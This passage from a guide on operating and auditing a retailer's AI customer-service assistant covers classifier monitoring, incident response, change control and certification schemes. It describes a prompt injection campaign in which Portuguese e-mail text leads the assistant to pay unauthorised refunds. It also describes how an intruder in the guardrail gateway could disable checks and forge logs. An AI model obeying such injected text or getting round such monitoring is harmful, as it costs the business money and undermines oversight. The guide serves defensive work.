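Refusals after the input checks are more informative than refusals by the checks themselves, because a message has to pass the checks before it can cause a tool call. If the payment software starts rejecting more refund requests, attacks are probably reaching the model. OWASP similarly suggests alerts for high rates of denied actions. Counting rejections misses attacks that stay within the refund policy, and a fault in the model can also raise the count.

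The retailer also sends the same 200 known attacks through the live classifier every night, using a dummy account. A fixed version of the classifier gives the same text the same score, so any difference from the previous night means something has changed. This test doesn't detect new kinds of attack. Clerks can find those more efficiently by reading the conversations behind disputed refunds and rejected tool calls than by reading random messages that passed the classifier. With ten missed attacks among nearly 99,000 passed messages, a clerk who read 200 random ones a day would find an attack about once every seven weeks.

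Customer appeals reveal false alarms. If the number of flagged messages is steady but more customers appeal, the classifier is probably flagging more legitimate messages. The trend in appeals is more useful than the total, because many blocked customers give up without appealing. Appeals also don't reveal attacks that the classifier missed.

Disagreement between clerks is another warning, provided the retailer measures it properly. Suppose two clerks judge the same flagged messages and each calls 8% of them attacks. If both were guessing, they would still agree 85% of the time, because most of their answers would be "harmless". *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

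κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When agreement falls from 95% to 90%, κ falls from 0.66 to 0.32, a loss of about half the agreement beyond chance. The clerks may be tired, or the attacks may have become harder to recognise, and a supervisor has to read the disputed cases to find out which.

Finally, the traffic itself can drift. The classifier misses 8% of English attacks and 40% of Portuguese ones, and about 6% of attacks are in Portuguese, which gives the overall miss rate of 10%. If the shop begins delivering to Portugal and the Portuguese share of attacks rises to 20%, the miss rate becomes

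0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 40% = 14.4%

although nobody has touched the classifier. The AISVS draft requires monitoring for such shifts in input at Level 1. At Level 3 it also requires companies to distinguish gradual, expected drift from sudden changes that nobody can explain, and to send the latter to security staff. More Portuguese messages after a launch in Lisbon are expected. A jump in the average score overnight, with the same customers and the same products, is not.

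### The gaps that NIST found

A real company would struggle to find published baselines to compare these numbers with. Rao and colleagues gathered complaints about monitoring from more than 200 people at three workshops in April and May 2025, and from 87 papers. Attendees said there were no standards to monitor against and it was often unclear what to measure. They wanted thresholds for how far a system may deviate from its baseline before somebody acts. The correct answers needed to measure accuracy often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Logs are scattered across distributed systems, and suppliers add features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them.

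Some of the gaps concern how people and AI systems interact. This subject made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected it. That would be a problem for the retailer, whose clerks are the last check on every large refund.

The report sorts opinions into themes but doesn't estimate how common or expensive each problem is, so a company can't use it to decide which to fix first. NIST (2026) still lists how often to monitor as an open question. Parts of the report are also out of date. One attendee was unsure "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and later that summer OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) offered guidelines on that subject.

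### How an update can undo a threshold

Suppose the data science team trains version 5 of the classifier. It separates attacks from harmless messages better than version 4, but it gives nearly every message a lower score. Somebody installs it without changing the threshold.

| Classifier | Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 0.8 | 10 | 999 | £2,499 |
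| Version 5 | 0.8 | 30 | 300 | £3,450 |
| Version 5 | 0.6 | 7 | 900 | £2,050 |

The better classifier triples the number of missed attacks, but it looks like a success because the clerks' queue shrinks by two thirds and fewer customers complain. The nightly run of known attacks would reveal the problem the next morning, and testing version 5 at several thresholds beforehand would have prevented it.

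An update to the main model can have a similar effect without changing any scores. If the old model ignored half of the attacks that reached it, a missed attack cost £50 on average, below the £80 at which 0.8 becomes cheaper than 0.9. If the new model follows instructions more readily and ignores only one in ten, the average rises to £90 and the retailer should switch from 0.9 to 0.8. This switch may be needed even if the supplier announces the new model as an improvement and it is one for most customers.

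### Change control and rollback

The retailer therefore treats the model version, system instructions, classifier, pattern rules, thresholds, tools and refund limits as one numbered release. Changing any of them creates a new release, which needs the fixed tests and the approvals in the threshold record. OWASP advises logging changes to models, prompts and safeguards because an unexplained change may be a sign of a break-in.

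A new release first goes to 5% of customers. They send about 5,000 messages a day, enough to notice within a day or two if false alarms have doubled. Only about five of those messages are attacks, too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, so a gradual launch can't replace attack testing.

Rolling back means restoring the whole release, including the threshold. If an engineer reinstalls version 4 of the classifier but leaves the threshold at 0.6, it will flag 3,996 harmless messages a day and the cost will rise to £6,294. Staff also need saved versions of the help pages and a way to rebuild the vector database from them, because an attacker's page can remain in the database after the original is deleted.

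The retailer can't always go back to the old model, because the supplier can withdraw it after 30 days' notice. If the new model then fails its tests, the only safe release may be one without the refund tool, so staff should test that release too before they need it.

### When an attack gets through

By noon one Tuesday, the payment software has rejected 140 requests for refunds on other people's orders, compared with about ten on a normal day. It has also paid 30 refunds of £45 to customers whose e-mails share a paragraph of courteous Portuguese. The response follows the stages in OWASP's guidance:

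1. **Triage.** Staff rate the severity, the scope and the urgency. Money is leaving, many accounts are involved, and it is still happening, so this is critical.
2. **Containment.** The payments manager revokes the assistant's key and freezes the refund queue. OWASP insists that containment must not depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction to the assistant to stop refunding would go to the model that the attacker has already fooled.
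3. **Preservation.** The security lead suspends the 90-day deletion for the affected conversations. Suspending it for every customer would be easier, but would throw away the privacy rules to investigate a few dozen accounts.
4. **Reconstruction.** The log shows which releases, scores and tool calls the cases have in common. If the model also produced an explanation of its reasoning, investigators treat it as more output, not as proof of why it acted.
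5. **Repair.** Testers add the paragraph to the fixed tests, and the retailer lowers the Portuguese threshold until it has a better classifier. Refunds resume only after the new release passes.
6. **Notification.** The retailer checks whether any reply exposed another customer's data, and its lawyers decide whom it must tell.

At Level 1, the AISVS draft calls for separate containment and investigation steps for each kind of AI incident, including prompt injection campaigns, poisoned data and stolen models. A single plan wouldn't work for all of them because, for example, freezing refunds doesn't fix a poisoned help page, which will keep misinforming customers until somebody restores a clean copy.

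### The guardrail as a target

Attackers can also target the guardrail software itself. Many companies run guardrails in a *gateway*, a program that every request to a model passes through. A gateway is a tempting target because it normally holds the keys to the company's accounts with model suppliers and can read every message. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, had security flaws in 2026.

An intruder in the retailer's gateway could raise the threshold to 1.0, copy customers' e-mails before the masking step, and run up a large bill with the supplier. The intruder could also make the gateway write false records, and the hash chain would not reveal them because it only detects changes made after a record is written.

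OWASP similarly warns that an AI agent used to monitor other agents is itself part of the attack surface. A monitoring agent that can read every conversation and suspend any account would be more useful to an attacker than the customer-service assistant.

The retailer gives the gateway as little power as it can. Its administration page isn't reachable from the internet, its supplier keys have spending limits, and a separate program compares its settings with the approved release every hour. The payment software keeps its own log and applies the refund policy to every request, regardless of the gateway's result.

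The full approval process takes days, which is too slow for urgent security patches because an attacker may need only hours. When a serious flaw becomes public, the retailer sends all refunds to clerks, installs the patch, runs the fixed set of tests, and only then gives the assistant its refund tool back. Handling refunds this way takes 30 hours of clerks' time a day.

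## Preparing evidence and passing an audit

Suppose a hotel chain wants to buy thousands of kettles from the retailer and have its staff report broken ones to the assistant. Before signing, the chain asks for proof that the guardrails work. The retailer has logs, test reports and a threshold record, but it produced nearly all of them itself. Their value to the chain as evidence depends on who checks them, against which criteria, and over what period.

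### Who does the checking

In a *self-assessment*, such as Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, the company answers questions about its own controls. This is inexpensive, and a false answer in the public registry could embarrass the company or harm it more seriously, but nobody outside the company has examined the logs.

In *customer due diligence*, the buyer does the checking. The hotel's security team would send its own questions, read the test reports and perhaps attack a copy of the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell an auditor to ask how a customer assesses its suppliers, and whether past reports influence the changes it requests from them. The hotel can focus the checks on what it needs, but the next buyer has to do its own.

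In an *attestation*, an independent practitioner, usually an accounting firm, examines a company's controls and gives an opinion in a report. The best-known example is SOC 2, which covers a service company's general controls. In a *certification*, an outside body checks the company or its product against a published standard and issues a certificate. An attestation report normally describes the tests and any exceptions, while a certificate may be a single page, so a buyer may learn more from the report even when it lists exceptions.

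*Accreditation* is a check on the certifier. For example, India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form on which a certifier shows where its procedures meet each clause of the rules for certifiers. Assessors then mark each clause yes or no.

None of these is the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

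### Design and operation

An auditor can separately assess a guardrail's *design effectiveness*, which is whether it would meet its purpose if it worked as described, and its *operating effectiveness*, which is whether it did work that way throughout a stated period.

A control can be well designed but not operate effectively, or operate effectively despite a flawed design. If a backup job switched off the retailer's well-designed classifier every Sunday night, the control would not be operating effectively. A filter that ran faultlessly for six months but scored only typed messages would have a design flaw.

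Design evidence includes the diagram of the input path, the settings and the approved threshold record. The auditor can also send an e-mail with hidden white text through a test copy and follow it through each step. Evidence of operation, such as logs, release approvals and the results of the nightly run of known attacks, has to come from the review period. A SOC 2 Type II report covers operation. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, defines it as an independent auditor's report on whether security controls worked over a review period. A Type I report covers design at a single date.

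Sampling affects how much evidence of operation is worth. Suppose the audit covers the 183 days from 1 June to 30 November, and the classifier was off for five of them. If the auditor examines 25 days chosen at random, the chance of missing all five is

(158 × 157 × 156 × 155 × 154) / (183 × 182 × 181 × 180 × 179) ≈ 48%

The retailer's log has the same fields for every message, so the auditor can avoid this risk by searching all of the roughly 18 million records for messages that reached the model without a score. This works only if the log is complete. One way to check is to compare the number of model calls in the log with the number on the supplier's invoice.

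### One requirement, from text to correction

The control specification for input validation in the AI Controls Matrix, AIS-09, requires organisations to validate, filter, modify or block input "against adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour". This is how the retailer's audit file treats it, with invented details:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | AIS-09, input validation |
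| Control | Software scores all untrusted text before the model receives it, and applies the approved threshold |
| Owner | Lead engineer |
| Evidence of design | List of sources with trust labels, diagram of the input path, threshold record with both approvals |
| Evidence of operation | Decision log, nightly results for 200 known attacks, release approvals, outside testers' report |
| Auditor's sample | Ten conversations for each of six sources |
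| Finding | One field written by customers has had no score since 14 September |
| Correction | Score the field, change the default label, examine past texts, retest |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) give six steps for auditing this control. They cover the written process, the technical filter, periodic red teaming, the red team's reports, monitoring of the filter's effectiveness, and regular reviews of the control. The guidelines name multilingual attacks and multimodal ones, which combine text with media such as pictures, so an auditor should ask how the classifier handles Portuguese e-mails and writing in photographs.

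The auditor takes ten conversations for each of the six sources: typed messages, e-mails, photographs, voice transcripts, help pages and order records. Some kinds of text are rare, so a random sample could miss them. If only 1% of conversations include a particular field, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 randomly chosen conversations will include it.

For each conversation, the auditor checks that every untrusted text has a score, that the threshold matches the one approved at the time, and that the software took the right action. If a clerk reviewed the message, the log should also include the clerk's decision.

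The retailer deletes e-mails and chats after 90 days, which limits this check. For a message from June, the auditor can confirm that a score of 0.93 led to a block but can't judge whether the score was right. For a message from November, the auditor can run the stored text through the same version of the classifier and compare the two scores. Agreeing on the sample before the period begins would let the retailer keep a small set of masked messages for longer.

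The auditor finds that ten of the order records contain text from a "reason for return" box, and none of them has a score. A release on 14 September added the box. The developer labelled it as a field written by the shop's software, like the price, so the text went to the model without going through the detectors. About 1,000 conversations a day include it, or about 78,000 by the end of November.

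A useful finding includes the requirement, what the auditor found, and the problem's extent, cause and potential harm. "Input validation needs improvement" would be too vague for the lead engineer to act on.

**The correction.** The retailer sends the new field through the classifier, which takes an afternoon. Fixing the cause takes longer, because any developer could make the same mistake with the next field. The retailer changes the software to treat new fields as untrusted until somebody approves another label, and adds an attack in the "reason for return" box to its fixed tests.

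The texts are still in the order database, so the retailer can also run all 78,000 through the classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 780 harmless texts as well as any attacks, and clerks need at least 39 hours to read the flagged texts. They find 11 attacks. The refund policy stopped ten, and one obtained £38.

For each finding, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a remediation plan with timestamps, a status, an owner and evidence of completion. It also expects a check after the fix goes live. The security lead does that check here so that the lead engineer doesn't approve their own fix.

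### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the management system. For the input filter, the auditor would probably ask which risk assessment led to it, who approved its threshold and what managers did after a failed nightly test. The filter's detection rate matters less in such an audit than whether the company measures it and acts on the result.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, the British standards body, says it had already certified businesses by then, including KPMG Australia, so some certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006.

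To stay independent, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may point out an opportunity for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell the retailer that no one is responsible for its Portuguese miss rate, but not which classifier to buy. NABCB also quotes the general standard for certifiers, which recognises waiting at least two years between doing a company's internal audits and certifying it as a way to reduce the conflict of interest.

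Every auditor on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but technical knowledge of the particular system can be divided among them. Together, they must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. At the retailer, for example, an auditor might start with a customer whose address the assistant revealed and work backwards to the masking rule and its last review.

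The standard also has a binding annex on audit time, which should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter audits. Another clause requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

According to StartISO's training course *Maintaining Compliance*, a certificate is valid for three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years. These shorter audits check that the management system still works.

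### HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance

HITRUST divides each requirement into numbered elements, which assessors examine separately. One draft requirement concerns extra protection against poisoned training data and inputs made to mislead a model. It requires the organisation to document an evaluation of whether it needs such protection, repeat the evaluation at least twice a year, revisit it after security incidents, and implement whatever it finds necessary. This would apply to the classifier that the retailer trained on old e-mails. If the retailer did one thorough evaluation in January and another the following January, the assessor would mark down the second element, the twice-yearly evaluation, even if the documents were excellent.

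Assessors look for a policy and a procedure behind each element, and both may be "written or undocumented" as HITRUST's scoring rubric defines those terms. In a draft for another requirement, which HITRUST files under input data validation, they also determine how often the company applied its risk treatment process to the issues it found. A retailer that logged 20 filter failures and applied the process to only five would do poorly on this requirement, even if its written policy for the filter was perfect.

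The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines deal more directly with the technology, but most steps require the auditor to verify only that something exists, is comprehensive or is regularly reviewed. The guidelines set no minimum detection rate, and the Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a filter that misses 40% of attacks written in Portuguese is adequate.

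The guidelines also tell the auditor to check whether existing reports, such as a SOC 2 report or a STAR entry, covered AI-specific risks. A company can have a clean SOC 2 report for its servers even if no one has tested the assistant that runs on them.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 for individual AI agents, and the release of 15 July 2026 has 51 current requirements. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the assessment and issues the certificate. Several requirements call for outside tests at least every three months, and the whole system is due for reassessment every year.

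Joe Sigman of Schellman, the first accredited audit firm, describes four stages in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026):

1. AIUC collects policies, technical documents and test procedures, and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and tests it for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms.

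Most companies take four to eight weeks to get certified. An auditor can't observe six months of operation in that time, so a new agent's first certificate depends mainly on its design and on how it behaved in tests. For an agent already in use, the auditor can also examine older logs. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

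The second stage would be a problem under ISO/IEC 42006, because the same organisation helps fix the gaps and issues the certificate. A separate audit firm examines the evidence, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Sensiba's service page, *How AIUC-1 Certification Works*, describes companies identifying gaps with the auditor rather than with AIUC. That could bring the auditor closer to checking its own advice.

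AIUC's submission includes an example much like the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company's evidence is the settings that restrict the tool, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retests and remaining risk, and the company using the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable. This pattern is worth following even if a company never applies for the certificate.

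The standard is less demanding about input filters. Requirement B005 calls for automated tools that filter input before it reaches the model. A company "may" also explain its threshold and periodically evaluate the filter's performance, but it doesn't have to. The retailer's threshold record would exceed the requirement, and a competitor that never examined its default threshold of 0.5 might still meet it. B005 is also optional, so a certified agent may have no such filter.

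| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines and who issues | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system | A certifier does both | Surveillance audits in the first two years, recertification after three |
| HITRUST | Requirements, element by element | An outside assessor examines, HITRUST issues | Set in some requirements, such as twice-yearly evaluations |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Controls in the AI Controls Matrix | An outside auditor examines, the Alliance lists the result | Independent assessment at least yearly, under the auditing guidelines |
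| AIUC-1 | An identified agent | An accredited auditor and AIUC examine, AIUC issues | Technical tests at least every three months, reassessment yearly |

BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that one firm can offer both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits. Using the same auditor for both could save time, provided the contracts keep the two scopes separate.

### Building a crosswalk

The four schemes overlap, so the retailer uses a crosswalk instead of preparing a separate file for each. The crosswalk works best when it starts from the control:

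1. Describe one control and the evidence it produces.
2. Copy the exact text of each related requirement, with its version and date.
3. Compare who must act, which inputs or outputs are covered, how often, and what proof the assessor wants.
4. Mark the match as direct or partial, and write down what is missing from every partial match.
5. Where the requirements are compatible, build to the strictest one.
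6. Give each row an owner who rechecks it when a framework changes.

These are some of the retailer's rows for its input filter:

| Requirement | Match | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| FINOS CN01, validate untrusted input and block or sanitise detections | Direct | Nothing, now that every field has a score |
| AIS-09, with its auditing guidelines | Partial | Red teaming in Portuguese |
| AIUC-1 B005, filter input before the model | Direct | Nothing |
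| AIUC-1 B002, detect and respond to adversarial input | Partial | A quarterly review of the detection rules |
| AI Act, Article 15, if the assistant becomes high-risk | Partial | A plan for resolving attacks that get through, and evidence that the limits on actions work |

Meeting the strictest requirement usually satisfies the others, as when a quarterly review also meets an annual requirement. This doesn't work when requirements conflict, as those in AISVS and HITRUST do on whether to log full prompts. The retailer then has to choose one and record the reason.

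The version matters because standards drop requirements. AIUC has retired E007, on approving system changes, and merged it with E004. If the crosswalk still cites E007, the evidence may still be sound, but an auditor will have reason to doubt that anyone has checked the crosswalk against the current standard.

Published crosswalks save time but can make frameworks seem to agree more than they do. Saxton's crosswalk, *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), compares the NIST framework with Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework. Of NIST's 72 items, 47 have a direct match and 25 a partial one. The partial matches don't show that a company following Saxton's framework has fully covered those 25 items, though a hurried reader might assume it has.

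According to the notes on the partial matches, Saxton's framework only partly meets NIST's GOVERN 1.2, which is about building the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, into policies and processes. The framework has a policy on permitted uses and a way to review AI projects against adopted principles, but no control requires the policies to cover all the characteristics. It also only partly meets GOVERN 1.5, on monitoring the risk management process. It has reviews and audits at set intervals but no planned monitoring between them, so an auditor would find a gap in the evidence for those periods.

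The 47 direct matches apply to controls at Level 3 of Saxton's framework, so a company that has implemented the same control at a lower level can't rely on them. The table also uses Saxton's own short descriptions of NIST's items, so a match may miss a condition in the original. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it the next day, rating confidence as high for 62 items and medium for ten. The ratings are useful for deciding which rows to check first, but nobody independent has confirmed them.

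The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) starts from risks instead. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. If the hotel's auditor asks about an ISO control and the retailer's engineers think in terms of prompt injection, the crosswalk can help them see how the two are related.

Two controls linked to the same vulnerability may need different evidence. An input filter and a clerk's approval of large refunds both reduce the harm from prompt injection, but the filter's logs don't show that the clerk reviewed the refunds. The crosswalk helps the retailer find relevant requirements, but the retailer then has to compare their texts.

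### Faults to look for before the auditor arrives

An internal reviewer can find many problems in a day or two by tracing a live setting or a recent message back to its approval and test. Four faults are worth looking for first.

| Fault | How to find it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter covers only typed text | Put the same harmless test phrase in a message, an e-mail, a photograph, a help page and an order field, then search the log for each score | A score for every source, and a rule that new sources are untrusted |
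| Nobody approved the threshold | Compare the live setting with the signed record | An approval based on error rates and costs, or a return to the approved value |
| An exception has no expiry date | List every customer, address or feature that bypasses a check | An owner, a reason and an end date for each exception |
| The tests used an older version | Compare the model, classifier and instructions in the test report with the live release | A new test of the current release |

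SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* advises companies to put adversarial content, rather than just a harmless phrase, in each source, then document which sources can change the system's behaviour.

Exceptions often start for good reasons. Suppose a wholesaler's order e-mails kept triggering the classifier in March, so an engineer exempted its address, intending the exemption to last a week. In November the exemption is still active, and anyone who takes over that mailbox can send the assistant unchecked instructions. An end date set in the software would have restored the check even if everyone had forgotten the exemption.

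An older test report is sometimes acceptable, depending on what has changed since the test. The results still apply if the retailer has only changed the colour of the chat window, but not if it has replaced the classifier. AIUC recommends mapping each change to the risks, controls and tests it affects, then reassessing only those parts if the company can show that the rest is unaffected.

### The dispute over certificates

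Critics say certificates reward paperwork. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy AIUC-1's requirements in categories that depend on judgement, particularly Safety and Society. AIUC-1's July 2026 text supports this criticism for Society, where both requirements allow a company to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. The criticism is weaker for Safety, which also calls for outside tests of harmful and out-of-scope output every three months.

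Scope is another weakness. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company applying for the certificate decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. A retailer could certify an assistant that answers questions about returns and leave out the refund tool. The certificate would be accurate but nearly useless to a hotel worried about payments. AIUC has since proposed definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it to the Financial Stability Board. Even so, each audit's scope needs to be in writing.

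Certificates also go out of date quickly. If the retailer makes two releases a month, a yearly audit can leave 24 releases unexamined, while quarterly tests would leave about six. Testing the agent itself can also reveal faults that no policy document would show.

How much it narrows the gap depends on the tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports over 5,000 adversarial scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. A library of that size helps find old weaknesses that have returned, but it doesn't replace testers who adapt their attacks. Mindgard adds that AIUC has published no procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, so a buyer can't assume that the certificate lapses immediately.

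Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents. AIUC's business interests are unusually close together, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and has an insurance business that uses them. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave some inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt it directly.

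The reply is partly convincing, but less so than it would be for an ordinary insurer. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices policies for a carrier that pays the claims, and isn't a licensed carrier itself. It earns commission, part of which may depend on losses staying low. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which is about developers of the most advanced models, argues for mandatory liability insurance because insurers would then back risk assessments with their own capital. By that reasoning, a commission is a weaker incentive than having to pay the claims.

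Other schemes share part of the problem, since companies also choose and pay their ISO certifiers and SOC 2 auditors. But outside bodies oversee those schemes, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", as would happen if its own tests had a blind spot.

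Much of the commentary also comes from companies with a commercial interest. Schellman and Sensiba sell AIUC-1 audits, and Mindgard sells security testing. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, presents the certificate in *AIUC-1 Certification* as a structured way for buyers to assess risk. These interests are a reason to discount the companies' claims about the value of the process, but they don't make their descriptions of it wrong.

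The evidence of adoption is mostly individual announcements. Recraft (2025) said in December 2025 that it was the first company in AI image generation to earn the certificate, and Mindgard names the voice company ElevenLabs as the first in any field. Mindgard also lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among companies "signing up early", but elsewhere in the same article it describes them as contributors to the standard, which doesn't mean they have passed an audit against it.

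There is little public evidence on whether certified companies have fewer incidents. Comparing them with uncertified companies wouldn't settle this, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply. A better study would follow similar agents before and after certification, count incidents the same way throughout, and include the companies that failed.

### What the retailer sends the hotel

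The retailer decides not to apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate yet. The one customer who has asked for proof mainly wants to know whether somebody could use the assistant to get refunds or guests' addresses. An outside audit of those two risks would answer that question more directly than a certificate, and would probably cost less.

The hotel receives a description of the assistant that gives the release number and names the model, classifier, tools and data sources. It also receives the auditor's report for June to November, which covers the missed "reason for return" field and its correction, and the outside testers' report, which gives the number of hours and attempts. Under the contract, the retailer must tell the hotel before adding a tool, raising a refund limit or changing the main model, and must repeat the affected tests.

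Zeltser similarly advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. In this case, the hotel's security team notices that the testers worked on release 41, while the live assistant is on release 43. The retailer can show that release 42 changed only a help page, but release 43 added Portuguese replies, which it has to test before the hotel signs.
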